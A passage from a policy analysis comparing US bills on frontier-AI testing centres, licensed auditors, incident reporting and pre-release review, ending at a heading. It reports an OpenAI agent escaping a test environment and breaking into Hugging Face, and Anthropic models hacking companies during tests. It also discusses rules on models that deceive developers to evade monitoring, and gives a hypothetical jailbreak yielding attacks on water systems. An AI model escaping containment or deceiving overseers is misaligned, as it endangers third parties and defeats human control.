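The government could also end up with two conflicting lists of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for identifying "covered frontier" models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Different officials would write the definition under H.R. 9363, and it would be public. The bill doesn't require the two to match, so one voluntary program could cover a model that the other doesn't.

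### What the Center could not do

Without regulatory or enforcement authority, the Center couldn't write binding rules, fine a company or delay a release. But the clause withholding this authority wouldn't affect the Commerce Department's powers under other laws, including the export controls it used against Anthropic in June.

Information that a covered entity gives the Center would be exempt from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on public access to government records. No one could publish it without the entity's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate an activity of the entity "related to such information".

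The third protection is the broadest because it would also bind states with their own AI laws. Its wording covers the information itself, not just the Center's copy. A developer might send the same incident report to the Center and to a state regulator, then argue that the state could no longer act on it. A court would probably resist this reading because it would let companies decide what their regulators may know, but the text doesn't rule it out. The drafters could fix this by adding a sentence that preserves existing reporting duties and lets regulators use any information they obtain independently.

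The bill doesn't define "regulate" either. A fine based on the company's disclosures would surely count, and an export control probably would too. A Pentagon decision not to buy the model looks more like procurement than regulation, so the prohibition probably wouldn't apply.

This is somewhat at odds with Rep. Jay Obernolte's argument that the Center's evaluations give industry regulators a common toolbox. Under his bill, those regulators could run the Center's tests themselves, but they couldn't use what a developer had told the Center as evidence against that developer.

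### If the Center found a serious flaw

Suppose an American developer signs an agreement and gives the Center an unreleased model. Testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to write working attacks on water plants' control systems.

The Center could tell the developer immediately and help fix the problem. If the testers had used classified methods, only company staff with security clearances could hear the details. The developer might fix the problem and ask for another test, or it might release the model the next morning. The Center couldn't require a delay, a fix or even a warning to customers. If the developer then ended the agreement, the Center couldn't insist on seeing the next version.

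The Center could also inform other agencies. The director could send an assessment directly to the National Security Council and OSTP, and the Center's second activity would cover sharing information so that others could reduce the risk. CISA might then warn water utilities about this kind of attack without publishing anything the developer had supplied. If the developer wouldn't cooperate, informing other agencies would be the most useful thing the Center could do, because it would help possible victims prepare.

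It is less clear whether a regulator could act on the finding. The regulator could argue that the finding belongs to the government because the Center's staff discovered the jailbreak. The developer could reply that the staff discovered it only because the developer shared the model. The regulator might avoid this dispute by waiting to repeat the test on the publicly released version, but by then attackers could be using the model too.

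The public might learn very little. The director could choose to publish an evaluation, but would have to leave out the developer's information unless the developer agreed, and the bill makes no exception for emergencies. The developer might also dispute the power to publish, because the publication clause applies to the paragraph on the Center's general evaluations, and voluntary agreements are in the paragraph before it. A well-written agreement would settle that question before testing began.

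Testers might find the same flaw in a model whose weights a Chinese company has published. The company would have told the Center nothing in confidence, so the director could publish the whole evaluation and any regulator could use it. The Center would therefore be freer to criticize a Chinese open-weight model than an unreleased American one. But its criticism might achieve less, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

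### S. 3952: more partners and a separate testing program

The Center's mission under the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Its 17 functions are much broader than the duties in H.R. 9363. They include support for red-teaming and a capability for blue-teaming, in which specialists review a system's defenses and suggest repairs. The Center would also develop ways to detect AI-generated content, list high-priority occupations for training, and look for ways the government could use AI against fraud.

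H.R. 9363 would have the director seek advice from businesses, academics and nonprofits as the director sees fit. S. 3952 would create a formal consortium of companies, researchers, federal laboratories and civil society groups, and require NIST's director to consult it at least once a quarter.

The biggest difference is who would do the testing. S. 3952's Center could assess AI systems, but NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a separate testbed program, with help from the national laboratories. That program would prioritize autonomous hacking, weaknesses in AI software, and threats involving weapons or critical infrastructure. Its officials would have to consider how their tests apply to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which could help someone create a pandemic. They would also hold a hackathon, an event where outsiders look for security problems.

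Within this program, companies could volunteer their foundation models for testing. The bill defines these as general models trained on "broad data at scale" and also includes agents and robots built on them. Because the definition is already in the bill, testing wouldn't have to wait 180 days for officials to write one. But that definition covers many models that nobody would call frontier, so officials would still need to choose which models to test.

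S. 3952 does not specifically require evaluations of models from foreign adversaries or comparisons with American ones. It would have NIST seek coalitions with like-minded governments on standards and research, and China could not join until the US Trade Representative found that it had kept its World Trade Organization commitments. H.R. 9363 would only let the director work with similar centers abroad, excluding those in adversary countries.

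The bill also covers much besides testing. It would create prize competitions and have science agencies release at least 20 curated datasets, according to MeriTalk. This breadth helps explain why groups that care mainly about innovation support it. In statements collected by the Office of Sen. Todd Young, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation praised the bill's research, public data and voluntary standards.

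### H.R. 8516: a research center with more discretion

Lieu's House bill, H.R. 8516, would create a center closer to a research program. NIST would have to establish it only if Congress provided the money, and NIST's director or a designee would run it. The bill lists evaluations among the activities the Center "may" carry out, so whoever runs it could leave them out. The bill sets out no process for testing agreements and does not require the Center to examine foreign models.

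Some of its requirements are firmer. The director would have to support research on AI risks "across several timescales", which seems to include dangers that today's systems don't yet pose. A consortium would look for gaps in the Center's work and recommend ways to fill them.

The bill would also let employees, companies and members of the public report breaches of scientific integrity anonymously. Staff could use this process if an official pressed them to soften an evaluation. This protection is useful because the office could not regulate, so it would have influence only if people believed its results.

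### How the three bills would treat a company's information

The bills differ considerably in what the government could do with information that a company volunteers.

| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt if the company considers it confidential | No special exemption |
| Access for other agencies | No specific limit | Only combined data that doesn't identify the company | No specific limit |
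| Use by regulators | Barred for activities related to the information | No separate bar | Barred for any activity of the company |
| Existing duties to report to government | Not addressed | Not addressed | Unchanged |

S. 3952 would protect companies' confidential material most tightly. In the example of the water plants, the Center could warn CISA in general terms but couldn't pass on the developer's confidential material, even to help defend the plants. The bill also has a drafting problem, because only NIST and the company could see confidential material in the joint testbed program. A literal reading would exclude the Energy Department staff who are supposed to help run the tests.

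Under H.R. 8516, a company would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill's bar on regulation is broader than H.R. 9363's, but its sentence on reporting duties makes it harder for a company to hide facts from a regulator by also sending them to the Center.

H.R. 9363 has the best arrangement for responding to a dangerous flaw because agencies could see the details and use them for defense. It would be even better if it included H.R. 8516's sentence on reporting duties.

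### Do companies share more with a body that can't punish them?

Supporters of a voluntary center can point out that if a developer's disclosures could lead to a fine, its lawyers would tell staff to disclose as little as possible. For the same reason, American pilots have long been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use the reports to punish them.

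The Center's record fits this argument, since leading developers have signed agreements that no law required. But without a comparison with a mandatory system, the record can't show that companies would have shared less with a regulator. They may also have signed to get free testing by government experts or to avoid stricter rules.

The other argument, which Kratsios makes, is that the Center should keep to what NIST does well. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him telling Obernolte's subcommittee that good standards would "empower the proliferation of this technology". The same argument can be made for safety. A regulator can't sensibly enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities until someone can measure them reliably, and the Center could develop and revise its tests faster than an agency could rewrite a binding rule.

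Companies would not have to accept the Center's tests or act on the results. A careful company would probably do both, but a careless one, or one racing to catch up, has the most reason to refuse. The Center would then know most about the developers that least needed its help. A company could also cooperate for years and then stop when it had a model with a problem it wanted to hide.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made a similar objection on 17 November. He argued that voluntary testing can't substitute for national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. H.R. 9363 would address his concern about private testers, since the Center could run classified evaluations. It wouldn't resolve his objection to voluntary testing,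 because he wants officials to look at powerful models before deployment, and under the bill they would see an unreleased model only if its developer let them.

Some in the industry also want more than a purely voluntary system. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the executive order on voluntary reviews by proposing mandatory third-party testing, as Lau and colleagues reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, later called for mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Amodei's proposal weakens the claim that mandatory testing would necessarily make developers hostile, though it doesn't show what other developers would tolerate.

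In the aviation example, pilots can speak freely to NASA, but the Federal Aviation Administration still inspects airlines and grounds unsafe aircraft using evidence it gathers itself. The need for candor is a good reason to keep the tester separate from the regulator, but it doesn't justify having no regulator, and H.R. 9363 wouldn't create one.

If Congress adds a regulator later, developers might already have given the Center years of information that the regulator couldn't use, and each enforcement case could begin with an argument over where a fact came from. Obernolte has talked of combining his AI bills for a single vote, so it would help if his drafters settled how the bar on using that information would work alongside the reporting and audit duties in his FRONTIER Act.

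The leading sponsors of all three bills seem to accept that a voluntary center isn't enough. Obernolte has the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) gives six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms, which Sen. Maria Cantwell, who helped introduce S. 3952, set out on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) presents federal testing as the framework's main theme in its headline. A center that measures well would help any of these plans, which is probably the best reason to pass H.R. 9363 even if one thinks it too weak.

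### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9363 has advanced the furthest. Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House on 18 June 2026 with Foushee and three Republicans, including the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin. On 25 June, the committee voted 29–0 to send it to the full House. Members put off disputes over the Center's budget and the number of experts it could hire, as Roll Call reported, which made a unanimous vote easier.

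Saxena reported that the bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September. On 24 November, House Republicans still hoped to pass Obernolte's wider AI package, which includes the Center, before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) ("Republicans in the US try to lock in weak AI regulation"). Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues reported.

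S. 3952 has been before the Senate Commerce Committee since it was introduced on 26 February. The last action BillTrack50 lists is a 19 March order for a star print, a corrected reprint of a bill. The 2024 version got further, winning the committee's approval.

Lieu introduced H.R. 8516 on 27 April. The bill's testing center is a small part of a package of more than 20 earlier proposals, and Broadband Breakfast still described the package as a proposal on 26 November. Lieu will be in a better position to promote the bill in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, but he would have to reintroduce it.

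## How would the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act supervise developers through outside auditors?

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would both require large developers to hire private auditors. A Commerce Department official would license the auditors and review their reports. The discussion draft gives this role to the Center's director, and the FRONTIER Act gives it to an under secretary whose post doesn't exist yet. Rep. Jay Obernolte wrote the plan with Rep. Lori Trahan. He also sponsors H.R. 9363, which would leave developers free to refuse testing.

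### Which companies and dangers the draft covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This definition would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

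The draft covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The two House bills on a voluntary center don't mention this last risk, loss of control.

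Auditors would have to judge whether a developer has reduced these risks to an acceptable level, which the draft defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and the draft provides no method for doing so. Each auditor would propose its own method when applying for a license, so two licensed auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

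### From the developer's safety plan to a fine

Section 111 of the draft sets out what developers must publish and report, section 112 covers the auditors, and section 102 makes the Center their supervisor. The process would work as follows:

1. Within a year of enactment, a large developer publishes a "frontier AI framework", a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. It explains how the company tests models, protects their weights, and decides whether to release them or use them internally. The company must then follow its plan.
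2. Before or at each release, the developer publishes a report on the new model with the results of its risk assessments. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue have to do this too.
3. The Center's director licenses auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. An applicant has to submit its methods and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry.
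4. The large developer hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Every six months, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough.
5. The auditor reports to the Center and recommends fixes. Within 30 days the developer sends the Center its response, along with the auditor's opinion of that response.
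6. The director reviews the reports, can require an extra audit, and can refer violations to the US attorney general.
7. The attorney general can go to court for an injunction or a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who have opted in can do the same.

The Center and the auditors therefore couldn't fine anyone themselves. An auditor could report a violation to the attorney general without going through the Center, and would have to do so within seven days if a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

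Developers would also have 15 days to tell the Center about a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights, loss of control or a failure of a model's safeguards. When lives are at risk, the draft would require a report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, so that agency could learn of a dangerous incident two weeks before the Center does. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* instead describes the 24-hour report as going to the Center.

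### What happens if the developer ignores the auditor

The fines in section 112 cover a developer that fails to hire an auditor, withholds access, doesn't send its response, destroys records too early or misleads the Center. They don't cover a developer that ignores the auditor's advice. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a developer might meet these requirements without ever having to do anything meaningful about inadequate safeguards.

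A developer could still be fined under section 111 for breaking its own framework, but this rewards companies that promise little. The Commerce secretary could raise the minimum that frameworks must promise by regulation, which Bullock considers one of the draft's strengths. He thinks the Center might also be able to use its auditing rules to deal with developers that ignore their auditors' advice. But courts have been skeptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly, so he would prefer a clear penalty in the statute. He seems right, since auditors are hired to find what needs fixing.

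The draft may also make it harder to use audit reports as evidence for its own fines. Section 102 has the same kind of confidentiality clause as H.R. 9363, which would bar any government from regulating a company's activity using related information that the company gave the Center under that section. Supervising auditors is one of the Center's duties under section 102, so a developer could argue that the clause covers its audit reports. A court would probably reject this, because the reports are submitted under section 112 and the draft expressly provides for enforcement. The drafters seem to have carried over a clause written for voluntary testing, and they should have limited it to such testing.

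The timetable is also tight. Large developers would need a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the Center had licensed one. The secretary could take up to five months of that year to set up the Center and appoint its director, who would then have to write the licensing rules. Unless Congress renewed them, the Center's section and the auditing requirements would both expire after three years, about two years after audits became compulsory.

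### Does the draft keep the Center in NIST?

Section 102 of the draft directs the Commerce secretary to establish the Center and appoint its director, but it doesn't say the Center would stay in NIST. H.R. 9363, which would add a section with the same number to the same law, places the Center "within" NIST. The draft would also have the secretary appoint the Center's staff, which NIST would normally do if the Center were one of its offices.

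Two clauses suggest, but don't establish, that the Center would be inside NIST. Section 102 would remove a limit of 15 on the technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority, and the rules on developers' transparency would appear on NIST's website. The director would also "collaborate" with NIST's laboratories, which could happen whether the Center is inside or outside NIST.

Bullock reads the draft as moving the Center out of NIST, and this is the better reading. Trahan's summary places the Center only "within the Department of Commerce", and her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists NIST among the bodies the Center would work with. Still, no clause forbids the secretary from leaving the Center's staff where they are. The draft is best described as making the Center a separate Commerce office in law, while leaving the secretary some freedom over how separate it is in practice.

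The move would make sense because the Center would become a regulator, while NIST mostly helps industry write voluntary standards. Michael Kratsios wants the Center to concentrate on that voluntary work. Under the draft, the Center's director could revoke an auditor's license, which would effectively shut down a firm with no other business.

### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, keeps most of the draft's safety provisions but drops its whistleblower protection and its sections on the workforce, research and cybersecurity. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart", though the bill also includes an emergency power to suspend models. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

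The bill sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. All frontier developers would publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a framework, an annual audit and an entry in a federal registry. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed auditor.

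| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of auditors | Director of the Center | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in a year | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| When that duty starts | One year after enactment | One year after the first license goes to an auditor able to take a client |
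| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Auditor's warning of imminent catastrophe | To the attorney general within seven days | To the Commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| Developer registry | None | Yes, renewed every year |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The starting date for licensed audits is an improvement because companies wouldn't have to hire licensed auditors before any existed. The revenue tests are less sensible, since a laboratory could spend $5 billion training models, sell nothing, and need neither a framework nor an audit. It would still have to report incidents, whereas the draft wouldn't have covered it at all.

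The FRONTIER Act's requirements for auditors of mid-sized developers are also weaker than they look, because these auditors would need only "demonstrated competence" and generally accepted methods, not a license. Illinois has a similar rule, and Bullock expects it to make auditors compete for business by being lenient with the companies that pay them. He thought federal licensing could prevent this, but the FRONTIER Act would license only the auditors of the biggest companies. It would still forbid a mid-sized developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar payment that depends on the audit's result.

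### Reporting an incident within 72 hours

The 72 hours would start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if it hasn't finished investigating. The developer would report to the under secretary through a confidential channel that members of the public could also use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

The FRONTIER Act would require faster reporting and change what counts as an incident. It drops the draft's category for failed safeguards, so a developer might not have to report a jailbreak that hadn't yet caused harm. It adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

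The act would probably have required OpenAI to report a July 2026 incident as a loss of control within three days of realizing that its agent was involved. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July.

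The other case is harder to classify. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The company could argue that it never lost control of the models because they were doing the hacking it had asked for, but against the wrong targets. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the under secretary would need to explain the term before developers argued for their own interpretations.

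Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Internal use matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. OpenAI's agent, for example, was partly running on an unreleased prototype.

### The new under secretary

The FRONTIER Act never mentions the Center or NIST. It gives nearly all of the regulatory work to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security", whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. The president appoints the other under secretaries of commerce, and the Senate must confirm them. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint officials below the top level, so the arrangement is probably lawful. But senators would have no confirmation hearing in which to question the person who regulates frontier AI.

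The under secretary would have to:

- write rules within 180 days on the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant
- set up the channels for incident and risk reports, and review every report that a developer sends
- license auditors, revoke licenses and read assessments of the biggest developers
- run the registry and collect its fees
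- review every two years whether to raise the thresholds for coverage
- report to Congress and the president each year from 2028.

The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time and settle disputes over what developers have blacked out of their auditors' public reports. Other officials would hold the main remaining powers: the attorney general could seek fines, and the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders, on which the under secretary would only advise.

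The registry would begin a year after enactment. A large developer would file a statement with its name, addresses, contacts and main owners, and renew it every year or when the details change. It couldn't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. The bill doesn't let the under secretary reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous, so registering is different from getting a license. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

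The under secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but couldn't lower it. If developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the bill until Congress amended it. This restriction is odd because the bill directs the under secretary to choose thresholds that cover dangerous models.

### Does the bill actually create the office?

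One criticism of the FRONTIER Act is that it barely creates the office it depends on, and the text supports most of this. The office appears only as item 21 in a list of definitions, and no separate section establishes it. The bill doesn't mention a budget, staff, special hiring powers, qualifications or a term of office. Its only source of money is the registration fee, which may cover only the cost of the registry. The draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center and let it charge fees for all of its regulatory work.

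The definition is probably enough to create the post in law, because it says the Commerce secretary "shall" make the appointment and later sections give the official specific duties. The secretary could assign existing employees to the office, and Congress could appropriate money for it. The lack of Senate confirmation might help, because the secretary could fill the post on the first day. But the act sets no deadline for the appointment, and it wouldn't require the staffing or funding to happen quickly either.

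The deadlines for the rules would run even while the post was vacant. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the under secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". The subjects may be narrow, but the under secretary would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, each with a period for public comment. This kind of rulemaking often takes a year or more. If the secretary took four months to choose someone, the new official would have two months left and perhaps no staff.

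If the under secretary's post stayed vacant for a long time, developers would still have to publish frameworks and hire ordinary auditors, because those duties start a year after enactment. But they would not have to hire licensed auditors until a year after an under secretary issued the first suitable license. A Commerce secretary who disliked audits by licensed auditors could therefore prevent them by not filling the post.

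After a year, the registry would require large developers to file with the under secretary before they could legally work on a frontier model. If the post were empty, nobody could receive the filing. No sensible court would fine a company for failing to do something impossible, but Congress could easily add a clause naming someone to act while the post is empty.

Other mistakes suggest that the sponsors wrote the bill in a hurry. Several clauses refer to definitions by letter although the list is numbered. The fines for the biggest developers cover violations of a subsection that only lets state officials opt in to reports, but not violations of the next subsection, on keeping records. These mistakes are easy to fix. The missing office is also easy to fix if the sponsors want to, because they could copy most of the necessary text from section 102 of their own draft.

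### What would happen to the existing Center

If the FRONTIER Act passed unchanged, the Center would remain in NIST without a statute establishing it. Its voluntary agreements would stay in place, but it would have no formal role in licensing auditors, reading their reports or responding to incidents. The Commerce Department would have one office that tests frontier models with the companies' permission and another that regulates those companies.

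Developers might still want the Center's help, because each framework would have to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess its risks and safeguards, and the bill doesn't rule out a government tester. The secretary could also have the Center's staff support the new under secretary, or give the Center's director both jobs. NIST's director already also serves as an under secretary.

But the secretary could just as easily move the Center's experts to the new office, where they would have legal deadlines to meet, and leave the Center with few people to test models. This is a serious risk because the Center is small, and the bill gives it no protection.

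Passing H.R. 9363 as well would write the Center into law, but it wouldn't connect the two offices. The bill's confidentiality clause would bar the new under secretary from regulating a developer using information that the developer had given the Center. Two officials in the same department could know about the same dangerous model, but only one would be allowed to act. The Center could still advise the under secretary on test methods, and the sponsors should at least require that.

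### Trahan's revision

Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, according to Politico's reporting, which Lau and colleagues summarized on 1 December. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also subject developers to disclosure rules and audits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal rules.

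At that point the revision was planned but had not been introduced, and Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes. Saxena reported that Obernolte had told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the original bill in November. Trahan may go ahead without him, since she will need him less once Democrats control the House in January.

The reported changes would probably give the under secretary more to read and auditors more to check. Audits of self-improvement could be especially demanding, because auditors would need to examine how a company uses AI in its own laboratory. None of the changes Lau and colleagues list would give the under secretary staff or money, so the revision could worsen the problem of the missing office.

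### Private auditors or government testers?

Trahan's office argues in its answers on the draft that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can draw on the same technology and talent as the developers. This is plausible for hiring, because a private firm can pay more than most government offices and doesn't need a new appropriation to add staff. It can also change its methods faster than an agency can rewrite a rule, and under both texts it would lose its license if its methods became obsolete.

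There may not be enough good auditors. The people who best understand frontier models often work, or used to work, for the companies that build them, and a strict rule on independence from the industry might exclude many of them. Apparently for this reason, the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed auditors, their capacity and their independence.

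The small number of clients is a bigger problem. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, Ripon Advance reported. An auditor might get most of its income from one of them, and could lose it if the company switched to a more lenient auditor. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, though they have far more potential clients than AI auditors would. Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies in 2002, after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts.

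Both bills address this mainly through licensing. An auditor would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception if the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. This exception is a good incentive because an auditor can best protect its license by warning honestly about problems.

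Both texts would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it leaves licensing as almost the only check on careless auditors. It would be safer if the under secretary assigned auditors to developers and paid the auditors from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for that, and it lets the under secretary set the rules on how licensed auditors earn their money.

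Government testers don't need to please a client, but they work for political appointees. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and it's far from certain that his department would make the audits a priority. Private auditors would face the same influence, because the official who licenses them would owe the job to the same secretary. Sending reports to state attorneys general would help somewhat, because the secretary couldn't keep a bad audit from all of them.

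Government testing has the clearest advantage when the work requires secret information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know which details are secret and which are already public. The Center can run classified tests with specialists from other agencies. Neither of Obernolte and Trahan's texts would give auditors security clearances or a right to classified threat information, even though the auditors would have to assess these risks.

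Unlike the Center, auditors would have a legal right to see inside the company. They could read internal records, question staff and find out whether managers had overruled a safety team. The Center can learn a lot from testing a model, but tests can't show whether that happened. A developer can also refuse to give the Center a model, while refusing access to a licensed auditor could cost it $1 million a day.

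The best system would therefore use both. The draft came closer to this by having one body test models and supervise auditors, so its staff could check an auditor's conclusions against their own results. Companies might then be more guarded in their voluntary dealings with the Center, but the auditors' right of access would largely make up for that. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could hire a specialist organization for part of an assessment, possibly one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have staff with clearances. It would be simpler for the Center to run the classified tests and send the under secretary the results.

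## Which bills would let a Commerce Department body or a new authority block a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Commerce secretary could suspend a model in an emergency, but developers would not need permission to release one. Some other proposals would make developers notify the government before a release and give an official time to block it. The strictest would require government approval before release, also called licensing. The difference matters most when officials are slow to act, because a developer could usually release the model without a response under a notice rule but not under a licensing rule.

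### The AI Safety Review Office of 2024

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) sets out a complete procedure for blocking a model and would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan, according to the Senate's print of the bill. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

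The president would have appointed the Office's head, the Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, with the Senate's consent. The nominee would have needed experience in national security. This arrangement is better than the FRONTIER Act's, under which the Commerce secretary alone would choose the regulator. The under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Eight agencies would each have lent the Office at least one employee for a year or more. The AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, would have stayed in NIST. It could have advised the Office and developers on reducing risks, but the under secretary would have made the decisions.

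The bill covered a model that met three conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.
- It was either a general model or one designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or hacking.
- Users in the United States had access to it.

The second condition was narrower than it looks, because the largest biology models of the time used about a hundredth of the computing power in the first condition. A specialized model that could help someone design a virus would probably have escaped review. The Commerce secretary would have had to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could have made them.

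The third condition contains a drafting mistake. Nobody outside the company has access to a model before its release, so a literal reading would have excluded every unreleased model from the bill's pre-deployment review. A court would probably have read the condition to cover models that American users were about to get, because the review would otherwise have had no purpose.

### How the review would have worked

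1. Within a year of enactment, the under secretary would design a standard evaluation and a scoring guide. The evaluation would measure how far a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks above a baseline.
2. The developer would run the evaluation on its own model and send in the results, with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model.
3. The under secretary could then open a review, score the results, ask for more material and decide whether the developer had reduced the risks enough.
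4. The review would have to finish within 90 days of the Office's accepting the notice. The under secretary would have five more days to tell the developer the result and, if the risks were still too high, prohibit deployment with an explanation.
5. The developer could ask for a second review, which would get priority and take up to 90 days. It could also ask the Commerce secretary to overrule the prohibition, and the secretary would have 90 days to answer.

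A developer that lost its first review and won its appeal could therefore have waited about six months.

The baseline in the first step was what a person could do without any covered model. A new model no more dangerous than one already on sale would therefore still have counted as adding risk, so developers couldn't have excused each release by pointing to the last one. But the baseline included smaller models below the computing threshold. If those became good at helping people make weapons, the baseline would rise and a larger model would look safer by comparison, even though the public would be in more danger.

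The under secretary could fine anyone who broke the rules up to $1 million a day, and a person who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The attorney general could also go to court to enforce the act.

### What the 2024 bill left open

S. 5616 required developers to test their models and give notice, and it banned the deployment of any model that the under secretary had prohibited, but it did not require developers to wait for the review. A developer could have given notice one day and released the model the next, before any prohibition was in place. If the developer had published the weights, a prohibition three months later would have achieved almost nothing. The Commerce secretary could probably have closed this gap by regulation, since the bill allowed the secretary to set timelines for developers' duties, but such an important rule belongs in the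 statute.

The bill also didn't specify a consequence for a late review. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the labor secretary didn't lose the power to act by missing a statutory deadline, since Congress hadn't specified that result. The under secretary might therefore have been able to prohibit a model on day 100. But the bill made notice within five days a condition of the power to prohibit, so an official who found a model dangerous and sent the notice on the sixth day might have lost in court.

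The Office would have depended heavily on the developer's own test results. It could have asked for more material, perhaps including the model itself, but the bill didn't require government staff to run any tests. The under secretary could have required tests only for the five listed risks, which did not include loss of control.

The appeal would have gone only to the under secretary's boss. A developer could presumably have sued afterwards under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies' decisions. But a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the model's commercial life.

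### The SAFE AI Act

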